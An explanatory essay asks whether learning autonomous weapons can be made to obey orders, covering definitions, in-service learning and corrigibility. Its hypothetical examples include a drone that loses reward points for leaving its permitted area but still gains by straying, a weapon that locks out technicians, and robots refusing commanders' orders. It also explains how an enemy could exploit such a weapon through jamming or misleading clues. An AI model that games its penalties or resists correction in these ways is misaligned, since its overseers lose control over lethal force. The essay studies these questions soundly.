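# Can autonomous weapons that learn be made to obey orders?

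## What autonomous weapons are and how the doubt about obedience arose

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can find and attack targets on its own once a person has switched it on. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. Newer ones increasingly rely on software that engineers train on examples rather than write rule by rule, and some future ones might keep learning while in service. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon needs it to obey orders about which targets to attack, what area to stay inside and when to break off an attack. Since the 2000s, some philosophers and engineers have doubted that anyone can rely on such weapons to obey, especially ones that learn.

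The best-known definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense, which published its first directive on the subject in 2012. The department defines it as a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". ("Engage" is the military word for attack.) Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view, shared by many states, scholars and campaigners. The 2012 text said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the January 2023 revision dropped the word "human". The change makes little difference, since the revised text defines an operator as a person.

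The wording has had less authority outside the United States. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March 2026 that international forums used no agreed definition, but according to Lundgren and Wood, the 2026 expert talks in Geneva produced one for lethal systems that is close to the American text. The American text may also change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

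The usual example of an older autonomous weapon is the Phalanx gun, which the US Navy mounts on its ships. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report for the US Office of Naval Research, describes it as a rapid-fire 20 mm gun with its own search and tracking radars. Its computer looks for approaching missiles, tracks them, evaluates the threat, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them. The Navy uses the fully automatic mode only as a last defence against missiles that have got past everything else. When the US Army set up a version on land in Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar rounds, there was a new worry that debris could fall on civilians nearby.

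A recent example is the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area for a target and then flies into it). Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites Ukrainian intelligence that Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025 and that its sensors and software reportedly let it pick out and attack targets without an operator. Ukraine is at war with Russia, so its account deserves some caution. After a 2021 United Nations report, some analysts made a similar claim about the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya, which the manufacturer disputes.

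Machine autonomy requires less than autonomy in moral philosophy, where an autonomous person makes choices and answers for them. Lin and colleagues define it as only the capacity to operate in the real world without outside control, for extended periods and in at least some areas of operation, once somebody has activated the machine. They accept that even a landmine might count as autonomous under this definition, though not as a robot, because a pressure switch doesn't think. Lundgren and Wood point out that the Pentagon's definition would also cover landmines, but a separate clause excludes them from the department's directive.

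The definition also leaves learning out, and Lundgren and Wood think it should. They argue that if learning in service were part of what makes a weapon autonomous, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful by definition, because no state could properly test a weapon whose program may keep changing. They are criticizing a 2022 definition by Taddeo and Blanchard. The criticism seems a little harsh, since in the passage they quote a weapon only "may" be able to change its own rules. But they are right to distinguish autonomy from learning, because a gun can fire by itself for thirty years without learning anything, and many programs that learn do not control weapons.

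### Degrees of human control

What an order can achieve depends on whether a person can still give one. The Pentagon sorts weapons into semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous systems. Academic writers describe the human as "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop", terms that only roughly match the Pentagon's.

A weapon with a human in the loop attacks only what an operator has selected. In the strictest arrangement, a person approves each attack. The Pentagon's semi-autonomous category is looser, because the operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and leave the rest to the weapon. Just Security describes a swarm of drones that sets off against a formation spotted twenty minutes earlier and arrives to find that the tanks have scattered. The Pentagon's directive does not make clear whether the operator's selection still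 covers a lone tank that supposedly belonged to the group.

With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can override it. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), most autonomous weapons need special approval from senior officials, once before development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons are exempt if they defend crewed ships or occupied bases against sudden or massed attack and fire only at objects, which is roughly what Phalanx does. But the operator may have too little time to intervene. Lin and colleagues asked in 2008 how much time a robot would have to allow for a soldier to override its decision to fire, and against a fast missile there may be hardly any.

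Operators can't always reach a weapon after launch. Radio works poorly under water, so many unmanned submarines surface from time to time to exchange messages and operate on their own in between. A drone built for places where the enemy jams radio, as the V2U reportedly is, may be out of contact for the whole attack. If so, its operators have to give it every instruction before launch and can't order it to stop during the attack.

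A weapon's class depends on how people use it as well as on how engineers built it. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as able to carry out an entire mission alone while an operator "on the loop" supervises. In 2023, though, its chief executive said that an operator still made the final call on each target. Jamming can also make a supervised weapon more autonomous, by cutting the radio link its operator would need to recall it. When Ukraine struck airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators chose the final targets on their screens, but the drones' onboard software could adjust their flight after they lost the radio signal.

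American policy leaves the degree of human control open. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that it had kept the phrase vague on purpose because the right level varies with the situation. Revised targeting doctrine from April 2026 anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

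The directive is firmer on what the weapon must do. Testing must give enough confidence that an autonomous weapon will complete its attacks within a time, an area and other limits that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or request further input from an operator. In effect, the directive requires obedience, and whether anyone can meet that requirement depends a good deal on how the software was developed.

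### Written rules and trained policies

Programmers can write a weapon's behaviour as rules. A ship's gun might have a rule to fire at any object that is approaching faster than a set speed, is on a course that will hit the ship, and gives no friendly signal. Another person can read the rule and dispute it before anyone uses the gun. If the gun fires at the wrong object, an investigator can check the conditions one at a time and find the one that caused the mistake.

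Rules of this kind work badly where nobody can state the conditions. For example, no one has managed to define the difference between a tank and a lorry in terms of the brightness of dots in a camera image. Engineers therefore train a *policy*, the general name for whatever turns a system's sensor readings into actions. It is usually a neural network, a long calculation with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. If x stands for the sensor readings and θ for all the adjustable numbers, the action is a = f(x; θ). Engineers write f and the procedure that adjusts θ, but the values in θ come from training, so θ contains no written rule for recognising lorries that someone could look up.

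*Supervised learning* is training on examples with known answers. People collect, say, a hundred thousand images and label each one "tank" or "not a tank". The training program runs an image through the network, compares the output with the label, shifts every number in θ slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and goes on to the next image. For N examples, with readings xᵢ and right answers yᵢ, it is looking for the θ that makes the average error

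(1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

as small as possible, where L measures how far an output falls from the right answer. The sum runs over the images in the collection and over nothing else, so a low average error is no guarantee for images unlike them.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a system with numerical rewards instead of right answers. The system acts, usually in a simulator, and receives rewards for what happens. The training program then adjusts θ so that actions which led to high totals become more likely. Over an attempt of T steps, it looks for the θ that maximizes the expected sum r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. The designers' wishes enter only through the rewards. Suppose a simulated drone earns ten points for each target it hits and loses five for each minute outside its permitted area. The designers may think of the five-point penalty as a prohibition, but it is only subtracted from the total, so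 a one-minute excursion that ends in a hit still gains the drone five points.

A written program can contain the line "if the stop signal arrives, cease fire", which somebody can check. A trained policy receives the stop signal as one more input among the sensor readings. The signal's effect depends on the parameters θ, so the policy will obey reliably only if training gave the signal the right effect in every situation that matters. Engineers can combine the two methods, for instance by placing a trained network that recognises tanks inside a written program that blocks any shot beyond a line on the map. How much such combinations help is one of the main points in dispute.

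### Where the doubt came from

In the early 2000s the United States was trying to automate its forces quickly. Congress had set targets for a third of operational deep-strike aircraft to be uncrewed by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The US Army's modernisation programme, Future Combat Systems, included plans for robotic vehicles alongside crewed ones. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, took that programme as his starting point in "Killer Robots" (2007). He asked who could fairly be held responsible if an autonomous weapon committed an atrocity, and part of his case was that its orders would not determine what it did.

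Lin, Bekey and Abney, who thank Sparrow in their preface, took up the engineering side a year later. The Navy was paying for their report and they did not want to stop the research, but they called it a "common misconception" that robots will do only what people have programmed them to do. They wrote that this belief dates from a time when one person could write and understand a whole program. Teams now write programs with millions of lines, and no member knows the whole program. Parts of a large program can interact in ways nobody expected or tested, so no individual can predict the effect of a given command "with absolute certainty". They added that complexity alone may produce behaviour nobody programmed, and that even rules as short as Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics lead to unexpected dilemmas.

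They also argued, separately and briefly, that apparently nobody can predict with reasonable certainty what a robot will learn from experience. If designers could predict it, they would program the robot that way from the start and skip the learning. Elsewhere in the report they explained that designers want robots to learn because nobody can program a robot for every eventuality, least of all in war. Learning is therefore attractive and worrying for the same reason. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) repeated the passage almost word for word in *Robots in War*.

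The belief called a "misconception" is literally true, since a computer carries out its program, and a training procedure is a program too. The mistake is to infer that the machine will do only what its programmers *expected*. The point about large programs does count against that inference, but it applies equally to airliners and power stations, whose software is also too big for one person to know. People rely on those because they are tested and designed to limit the effects of faults, and no weapon, including a rifle, offers absolute certainty.

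The argument about learning is weaker than it looks. Designers often train a system because they cannot write the rule down, but they may still have a fair idea of how it will perform. The engineers of a chess program cannot foresee its moves, but they can safely predict that it will beat them. For a weapon, the useful prediction is whether it will stay within its orders, which doesn't require foreseeing each movement. Lin and colleagues do not show that this prediction cannot be made, but they give a reason to ask for evidence that it can, especially where a robot works in the open rather than in an orderly factory.

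The accidents Lin and colleagues cite do not settle the matter. In October 2007 a semi-autonomous South African army cannon malfunctioned, killing nine friendly soldiers and wounding fourteen. In April 2008 the US Army reportedly grounded several armed SWORDS robots in Iraq. According to early accounts, the robots had pointed their guns at friendly troops without a command. According to later ones, this did not happen and the only malfunctions came before deployment. Lin and colleagues attribute neither case to learning. The cannon accident is evidence that armed machines can fail with terrible results, but that was already undisputed, and the facts about SWORDS were still unclear when they wrote.

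People who disagree over whether such weapons will obey often have different questions in mind. One is what obedience in a machine would be, which is not obvious. Lin and colleagues list a robot's refusal of a legitimate order among the dangers, and they also wonder whether a robot might hold back a missile, against its supervisor's command, because it finds far more civilians than insurgents in a house. Even if people agree on what they want, whether engineers can build a weapon that obeys in that sense is a technical problem. Showing in advance that they have succeeded is harder, since a weapon might be perfectly reliable without its owners being able to know it. Answering these questions would not settle who is responsible for a wrongful attack. A commander may be to blame for what an obedient weapon did, and perhaps also for having trusted one that turned out not to be obedient.

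## Learning before deployment and learning in the field

Commanders who trust a weapon because it passed its tests assume that the weapon they launch still behaves like the one the engineers tested. Whether that assumption is safe depends on when the weapon learns. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), distinguishes offline learning, which happens in a training phase, from online learning, which happens while the system is in use. A writer in Defense Acquisition (2025), an American magazine about military purchasing, draws a similar distinction between "Learned AI" and "Learning AI". Two categories are too few for weapons, because a weapon can change between missions without changing during one, and it can start to behave differently while its parameters stay the same.

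### What can change after the last test

The simplest arrangement is to train a network and then freeze it. The engineers fix every number in θ, test the result and install identical copies in all the weapons. Nothing inside the weapon changes after the last test, so in a = f(x; θ) the same sensor readings x always lead to the same action a. The weapon acts differently only when changes in the world outside change its readings, unless its program makes some choices at random. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a robot vacuum cleaner that turns left or right at random when it meets an obstacle, and they note that such programs are rare in weapons and aircraft controls.

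Armed forces can also retrain a weapon between missions. Engineers use recordings the weapon brings back to train a new θ, which they install before the next launch. Any of the weapon's behaviour may then differ from what earlier tests showed, even behaviour nobody wanted to alter, because training changes many numbers at once and each number affects many responses. But the new version stays fixed until the next round of training, so engineers can test it. According to the Congressional Research Service, American policy requires a weapon to go through testing and evaluation again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning.

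If the parameters change during the mission, nobody can test the new values before the weapon acts on them. Boulanin and Verbruggen warned that unless engineers freeze the learning algorithm at the end of training, a deployed system might learn something nobody meant it to learn. Two copies that leave the same base with the same parameters will encounter different things and may behave differently by the time they return, so testing one becomes less and less useful for predicting what the other will do. Engineers can limit the change by letting only some parameters vary. A drone might learn to fly with a damaged wing while its target-selection software stays frozen. How worrying this kind of learning is therefore depends a great deal on which part of the weapon learns.

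Finally, the parameters can stay frozen while the system keeps a memory. The clearest case is an agent built on a language model. A language model is a large network trained on text, and an agent is a program that lets such a model take actions step by step towards a goal. The model's output depends on its *context*, which is all the text the program feeds into it at that moment, including instructions, incoming reports and notes the agent saved earlier. Suppose an agent that helps to choose targets saves a note that white pickup trucks in a certain valley carried mortars. The next day the program feeds the note back in, and the same picture of a white pickup may produce a different answer. If m is the memory, the action is a = f(x, m; θ). After the last test, θ stays fixed, but m can hold anything the agent has recorded since, and testers can try only a few of the possible memories.

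Whether an agent learns when it saves a note is debatable. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson, whom Boulanin and Verbruggen quote, said that a machine learns whenever it changes its structure, program or data so that its expected performance improves. A saved note could meet that test. But Nilsson also thought that calling some changes learning, such as adding a record to a database, does not make them easier to understand. The label matters little to a commander, because a note can lead to an attack just as a changed parameter can. In practice, though, an operator can read and delete an agent's notes but cannot look up a lesson stored in its parameters.

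### A worked example

A very small classifier is enough to show how learning during a mission can change what a weapon does while its rules stay the same. Suppose a weapon's software gives each vehicle a score p between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a military target, and the weapon may fire only if p is 0.8 or above. For one type of vehicle, say a civilian lorry, the score is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w + b)))

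where b is fixed at −1 and w is a number that learning can adjust. At launch w is 0, so p = 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27, and the weapon holds its fire. A real classifier would have millions of adjustable numbers in place of w, but engineers adjust them by much the same method.

After each encounter the software labels the vehicle "military" or "not military" and adjusts w. If the label is "military", it adds 0.5(1 − p) to w. The factor 0.5 sets the speed of learning, and (1 − p) is the gap between the current score and 1, the score that would match the label, so the steps are large at first and shrink as p rises. Suppose the labels are wrong because the software labels a vehicle "military" whenever it picks up army radio traffic nearby, and the lorries happen to share a road with an army convoy.

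| Wrongly labelled encounters | w | p | May the weapon fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.27 | No |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.35 | No |
| 4 | 1.23 | 0.56 | No |
| 8 | 1.97 | 0.73 | No |
| 11 | 2.35 | 0.79 | No |
| 12 | 2.45 | 0.81 | Yes |

After the twelfth encounter the weapon may attack civilian lorries without breaking its firing rule, which nobody has changed. An inspector who compared the software before and after the mission would find the same threshold of 0.8. But the meaning of the score has changed, and so has the set of vehicles that the rule allows the weapon to attack. Even a test after the eleventh encounter would have shown the weapon holding its fire.

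The example relies on a harsh assumption, which is that all twelve labels are wrong in the same direction. A correct label would subtract 0.5p from w, and a single one after the twelfth encounter would bring p back down to 0.74. More generally, if a share q of the labels is wrong, the average change in w per encounter is

0.5q(1 − p) − 0.5(1 − q)p = 0.5(q − p)

so p tends to drift towards q. It would hover around 0.8 only if about four labels in five were wrong. Scattered mistakes would mostly cancel out, although an unlucky run of them could still push the score over the line for a while. The danger comes from a mistake that repeats itself. Unfortunately, mistakes in the field may well repeat themselves, because the same misleading clue produces the same wrong label each time, and an enemy who worked out which clue the software uses could supply it on purpose.

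The outcome would be different under the other arrangements. In a frozen weapon, w would stay at 0 and the lorries would keep their score of 0.27, however many of them drove past with the convoy. If engineers retrained the weapon overnight on the same twelve bad labels, they could end up with the same w of 2.45, but they could also test the new version on a lorry before the next mission and notice the score of 0.81. In a weapon with a memory, the harm could occur while w stayed at 0. Suppose the software adds a number m, calculated from its saved notes, to the sum w + b. If the notes raise m from 0 to 2.5, the lorry's score rises from 0.27 to 0.82, and engineers who checked the parameters would find nothing wrong.

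### Surprises from a frozen weapon

Freezing a weapon prevents it from learning the wrong thing after launch, but it can't keep the world as it was during training. Engineers call a difference between the situations in training and those in use *distribution shift*. Its effect can be large even if the weapon's skill at each separate task stays exactly the same. Imagine a frozen classifier that mislabels 1% of vehicles on dry ground and 40% of vehicles under snow. If 2% of the test pictures show snow, its overall error rate in the test is

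0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 40% ≈ 1.8%

which looks respectable. If the army then uses the weapon in a winter campaign where 90% of the vehicles have snow on them, the error rate is

0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 40% ≈ 36%

The test result was accurate, but it described a different mixture of vehicles.

War makes shifts of this kind likely, because armies move, seasons change and enemies adapt. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) point out that the longer a conflict lasts, the less the original training data may resemble it. They give the example of a change of uniform, which could confuse a system that recognises combatants by their clothes. Their white paper argues for stricter regulation, and its scenarios are hypothetical. The basic problem is older than the current interest in machine learning. Boulanin and Verbruggen reported that automatic target recognition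 had existed since the 1970s and that its performance still dropped rapidly in bad weather and cluttered surroundings.

On its first flight, a weapon trained in a simulator may meet conditions that differ from those it trained in, because no simulator reproduces everything. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, from GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, concludes from the experience of driverless cars that some hidden failures appear only in real-world testing.

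A frozen weapon can also fail under conditions much like those of its tests. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes some trained models as brittle, meaning that a very small change in the input can cause a sharp change in the output. It compares them with aircraft, which also behave erratically in some conditions, notably near the speed of sound. Engineers know from physics to expect trouble there, but for most machine learning no theory predicts where the trouble will be. Testers who measure performance at a few points and assume that it varies smoothly in between will tend to overestimate how predictable the system is. They may also struggle to repeat a failure if they can't recreate the exact input that caused it.

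Although these problems are a reason not to treat freezing as a cure, they don't make all the arrangements equally doubtful. When a frozen weapon fails, every other copy has the same fault, and investigators can study the network that failed. If the weapon has kept learning since the failure, that network may no longer exist unless somebody saved a copy. But never updating a weapon is also risky, because, as Colijn and Podar describe, a model degrades when the world changes and nobody retrains it. Retraining between missions looks like the natural compromise, because the weapon can learn to recognize a new uniform and engineers have a chance to check the result. It is less clear whether they can check it well enough, because a system that keeps changing is hard to test.

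### Learning in existing weapons

In 2017 machine learning had hardly reached weapons in service. Boulanin and Verbruggen built a dataset of 381 military systems, 175 of them armed, from countries that make most of the world's arms. They concluded that the use of machine learning in weapons was still experimental, because nobody could predict well enough what such systems would do. The homing systems they examined followed a signal or heat signature that engineers had stored in advance, and none could learn a new one after launch. They thought deployed weapons were unlikely to use machine learning soon unless engineers found a way to verify it, especially for systems that keep learning while in use. But they expected armed forces to start using deep learning to train target-recognition systems, perhaps to tell military objects from civilian ones.

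The part of that assessment about deployment is now out of date. According to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), a growing number of deployed weapon systems already use machine learning, including drones, uncrewed boats and submarines, and platforms that help commanders choose targets. This is good evidence that armed forces now use systems that learned before deployment, but it doesn't show whether any of them continue to learn afterwards.

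There is much less evidence about learning in service. In its guidance for testers, the Department of Defense says that systems with machine learning can continue to learn and change during operation and that tests must allow for this, but it doesn't name a weapon that does so. It also lists automated defensive weapons and electronic warfare among the uses of reinforcement learning, but it cites only a general textbook there and leaves a fuller treatment to later editions, as military uses emerge. The guidance doesn't show whether such weapons are in service or, if they are, whether they keep learning once deployed.

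The Pentagon has at least stated an intention to use agents with a memory. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that in a January 2026 memo the Pentagon foresees agentic programs for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The phrase could cover an agent that picks targets or one that only passes messages between people who do, and it leaves open how much the agent would remember from one task to the next.

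None of these publications identifies a fielded weapon whose parameters change during a mission, but that is only weak evidence that no such weapon exists. American officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service noted in March 2026, and other governments have little reason to be more open about their software. Outsiders could not easily find out, because a drone that updates its parameters in flight looks the same as one that doesn't. Congress has required the Pentagon to report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, but those reports go to the congressional defence committees. The public evidence does not yet show either that learning weapons are in the field or that armed forces have ruled them out.

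### Whether learning belongs in the definition

Some writers would say that a weapon that can't learn is not really autonomous. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) describe a common usage in which "automatic" machines respond mechanically to their surroundings, "automated" ones follow more complex rules, and only machines with some ability to teach themselves are "autonomous". They do not defend this scheme, and they add that many real machines fall in between. But the idea behind it is sensible. A machine that follows fixed rules, however elaborate, carries out its programmers' decisions, while one that revises its own rules comes closer to governing itself, which is what the Greek roots of "autonomy" mean.

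Lundgren and Wood object that a definition requiring learning in service would make every autonomous weapon unlawful under two articles of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires a state to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, which they think is impossible for a weapon that may rewrite its own program. Article 51 forbids attacks whose effects the attacker can't limit, and they think an unpredictable learning weapon would break this rule. If they are right, the definition would settle the case for a ban before anyone had discussed an actual weapon.

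This argument doesn't settle how autonomy should be defined. If autonomy did involve learning, a definition that said so would be correct even if some people disliked its legal consequences. Lundgren and Wood partly accept this. They say that the right definition may not always be neutral, but that people should prefer a neutral one where a reasonable one exists. Their legal premise is also too broad if "learning in service" includes retraining between missions, because a retrained weapon stays fixed long enough for a state to review it again. The premise is most plausible for weapons that change how they select targets during a mission.

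Lundgren and Wood's case against Taddeo and Blanchard has a further weakness. Taddeo and Blanchard's definition mentions learning only as something a weapon "may" do. The only change it requires a weapon to be capable of is altering its own "internal states" in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood take this to go far beyond in-service learning and say that deploying any weapon with such a capability would be illegal. On an ordinary reading, the phrase covers much smaller changes. A homing missile changes its internal state whenever it updates its estimate of the target's position, and the Phalanx gun does so when it switches from searching to tracking. In the notation used above, m changes and θ does not. Unless Taddeo and Blanchard mean something more ambitious, navies have been using weapons that meet this requirement for decades.

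A better reason to leave learning out of the definition of autonomy is that a treaty on autonomous weapons would otherwise not cover weapons with frozen networks. A drone that searched a town for an hour with a frozen network and attacked whatever scored above 0.8 would count as merely automated. A government could escape the treaty by freezing its weapons' parameters, or by saying that it had, and an inspector would find the claim hard to check. Lundgren and Wood give a real example of a definition that worked this way. The British Ministry of Defence used to reserve "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", so it could say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. A frozen drone would endanger the people near it whatever its owners called it, and distribution shift could make it behave in ways its owners did not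 expect.

The Department of Defense takes a similar position from an engineering perspective. Its guidebook describes autonomy as people delegating a task to a machine, with AI as one way to carry it out. Engineers may change the method during development without changing the task.

Lundgren and Wood leave learning out of their short basic definition, but they let writers add terms to it, such as whether a weapon targets people, flies in a swarm, or learns in service. They think the learning term would help identify weapons that states should ban in advance. Yet the sample definition they offer at that point covers a weapon's level of autonomy without mentioning learning. A more useful addition would state which parameters or memories can change, at what stage they can change, and whether anyone can test the result before the weapon next attacks.

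## What it would mean for a weapon to obey an order

Suppose a lieutenant tells a drone to watch a bridge and attack any enemy tank that crosses it before dusk. That is an *order*, an instruction that an authorised person gives before or during a mission. Instructions to hold fire, stop or return are also orders. The drone may also be under a *standing constraint*, a limit that applies throughout the mission, such as a ban on firing within 200 metres of a hospital. Many standing constraints come from the rules of engagement, which set out when troops may open fire.

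A soldier obeys an order by doing what was ordered because it was ordered. A drone has no reasons of that kind, but its action can depend mechanically on the order. The action is a = f(x, o; θ), where o is the order, and x and θ are again the sensor readings and the adjustable numbers. The drone obeys only if a depends on o in the right way. If a lieutenant recalls the drone at 13:59 and it flies home at 14:00 because its battery is low, it has not obeyed the recall, because it would have flown home anyway.

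For its behaviour to depend on the order in the right way, the drone has to do at least five things. It has to recognise who may give it orders, so that it acts on the lieutenant's message but ignores the same message from an enemy. It has to interpret the order as the lieutenant intended, which presumably excludes a wrecked tank carried across the bridge on a lorry. It has to rank the order against earlier orders and standing constraints, and hold its fire if the bridge is 150 metres from a hospital. It has to act on the order. It also has to keep following the order as circumstances change, which includes stopping at dusk or when the tank's crew surrenders.

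The roboticists Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, propose a similar list of five conditions for a robot to accept an instruction. It must know how to do the task, be physically able to do it, be able to do it right now, have a social role that obliges it to, and break no moral or other norm by doing it. They treat understanding as an earlier step, because somebody can understand the request "Could you deliver the package?" without agreeing to it. Their list covers only whether the robot accepts the instruction, but for a weapon that may fly for hours after its last message, much of the difficulty comes after that.

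A weapon can do well on each condition and still obey rather badly. If it met each of the five for 99% of orders, and the failures were independent, it would meet all five for only 0.99⁵ ≈ 95% of orders and fail about one in twenty. Real failures often have a common cause, such as smoke that hides both a tank and its crew's white flag, so the overall rate might be better than 95%, but testing any one condition would not reveal it.

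### Obedience, reliability, lawfulness and corrigibility

People easily mistake three other properties for obedience. A weapon is reliable if it consistently does what its builders designed it to do. It is lawful if its behaviour stays within the laws of war. It is *corrigible* if it lets the people in charge correct, stop or change it. In principle, a weapon could have any one of these four properties without the others.

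| Only property present | Example |
|---|---|
| Obedience | A drone that sets about any order, including one to bomb a market, but often crashes on the way and locks out technicians who try to change its software |
| Reliability | A mine in a village square that explodes every time someone steps on it or tries to disarm it |
| Lawfulness | A drone that ignores its orders, often breaks down and has no working off switch, but only ever fires at enemy tanks in open desert |
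| Corrigibility | A prototype that garbles its orders and fires erratically at whatever moves, but lets its engineers switch it off by hand and rewrite its software |

Obedience is hardest to distinguish from corrigibility, because a weapon that stops when its commander orders it to stop shows both. The two differ when people correct the weapon by changing it directly instead of giving it an order, as when a technician installs a new θ. Even the drone in the first row is a borderline case, since its commander might order it to let the technicians in. A separate theoretical literature addresses whether a learning system would accept such interference.

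Confusing obedience with reliability is more dangerous in practice. A gun that jams is unreliable, but one that works flawlessly and fires at vehicles its crew told it to spare is disobedient, and the better it works, the more harm it does. Testers can't use a record of hits on a test range to tell these faults apart unless they also gave orders not to fire.

### Late orders, bad wording and rival officers

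If a drone loses its radio link at 13:55, its operator sends a recall at 14:00, and the drone attacks its assigned target at 14:04, it has not disobeyed, because the recall doesn't reach it until the link returns at 14:06. If it then attacks a second target at 14:08, it has disobeyed. A missile that receives the recall two seconds before impact, too late to turn, would not be disobedient either, because it would fail Briggs and Scheutz's condition of being able to do the task right now.

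This verdict is little comfort to the commander, since the people at the first target are dead either way. The commander can give an order in advance in case the drone loses contact, such as "return if you hear nothing for ten minutes". But if silence means return, an enemy can send the whole force home with a jammer, and if it means carry on, the same jammer can block every recall. Messages can also arrive in the wrong sequence. An order to advance sent at 13:50 may reach the drone after a recall sent at 14:00, so the drone has to rank orders by when they were sent.

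An order can arrive on time and still fail because of its wording. If an officer says "hold fire until I get back" and dies on the way, the order, taken literally, requires the weapon to hold fire for ever. *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law* (Maurer, 2026) contains a grimmer example. In November 2025, American news organisations reported that the US defence secretary had given an order to "kill them all" during a strike on a boat that allegedly carried drug traffickers. Two people survived the first missile. Maurer treats the report as unconfirmed, and when he wrote, it was not clear whether the admiral in charge had taken the words as authority for a second missile. He thinks the words, if spoken, could only mean that nobody should live, which would make the order plainly illegal. A more charitable listener might have taken them as a crude way of saying that the attack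 had to succeed.

The US Army tells soldiers who think an order is unlawful or immoral to look for its "original intent", if necessary by asking the person who gave it. Some researchers want machines to do something similar. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) extends a machine's task from understanding an instruction to understanding the plan behind it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) analyses robots that treat orders as evidence of what a person wants and then act on their estimate. But that estimate may be wrong. The robot would then depart from a good order, and its commander might not expect it to, whereas a weapon that followed orders literally would be predictable.

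One cautious compromise is to let a weapon's estimate of the officer's intentions cancel an attack but never add one. The weapon may then carry out only attacks that the order's wording allows and that, according to the estimate, the officer would want. The wording allows an attack on the shipwrecked survivors, but any decent estimate would rule it out. The compromise works badly when holding fire is the dangerous option, as it is for a weapon that protects a convoy from rockets.

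Finally, two captains of equal rank may give opposite orders. Lin and colleagues note that conflicting instructions from two people could paralyse the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. Briggs and Scheutz let "supervisors" set most goals and reserve some for "administrators", but under their rules one supervisor's wish is enough to create an obligation, so if two supervisors disagreed, the robot would be obliged to do both things. Armies mostly avoid the problem by putting one person in command of each unit, and engineers could copy that. They could also make the weapon obey whichever captain orders it to hold fire. That would give each captain a veto, which seems right for any attack that can wait. It would not help against a rogue officer who had sole control of the weapon, a danger Lin and colleagues compare to that of nuclear weapons in the wrong hands.

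### When a weapon should refuse

A machine refuses an order when its program registers the order but does not carry it out because another rule outranks it. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues think it is critical that robots able to take spoken commands can reject harmful ones. Whether weapons should also be able to reject harmful orders depends partly on what people expect of soldiers.

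According to a teaching text from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), soldiers who carry out an illegal order are guilty of a war crime if they knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, the circumstances that made it unlawful. A superior's order is no defence, so soldiers must refuse a command they believe to be unlawful, out of a higher loyalty to their state and its laws.

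American law makes refusal riskier than this suggests. Maurer explains that courts-martial presume an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and that subordinates disobey it at their peril. The presumption does not protect a "patently illegal" order, such as one to commit a crime, but military law has no exact definition of an unlawful order. A paper on a 2025 survey of American troops states that the military code obliges soldiers to disobey unlawful orders. Maurer denies that the code punishes anyone for failing to do so, and the text he quotes supports him, since it mentions only failures to obey lawful orders. Soldiers who obey an unlawful order can instead be prosecuted for the crime they were told to commit, if a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have recognised the order as unlawful. An order to shoot unarmed children clearly meets that test. Maurer thinks most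 problematic orders are much less clear, and for those the presumption favours obedience.

Lin and colleagues ask what should happen when the doubtful order goes to a robot. In their fullest version of the example, a commander orders it to attack a house that harbours insurgents. Its sensors, which can see through walls, detect many children inside. The robot is programmed, in line with the rules of engagement, to minimise civilian casualties, so it refuses. Lin and colleagues leave open whether people should defer to the robot, which may know more about the situation, or to the officer, who as far as he or she knows has given a legitimate order. But they worry about discipline, because armed forces can't function unless people follow legitimate orders, and letting robots refuse might expand the circumstances in which human soldiers may refuse, "for better or worse".

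The worry about discipline seems overstated for this example. The rule about civilians came from military authority, so the robot does not reject that authority when it ranks the rule above an order. Following standing constraints is part of obedience, and the same rules of engagement already bind soldiers. The worry would be stronger if the robot refused because its software had concluded that the war was unjust.

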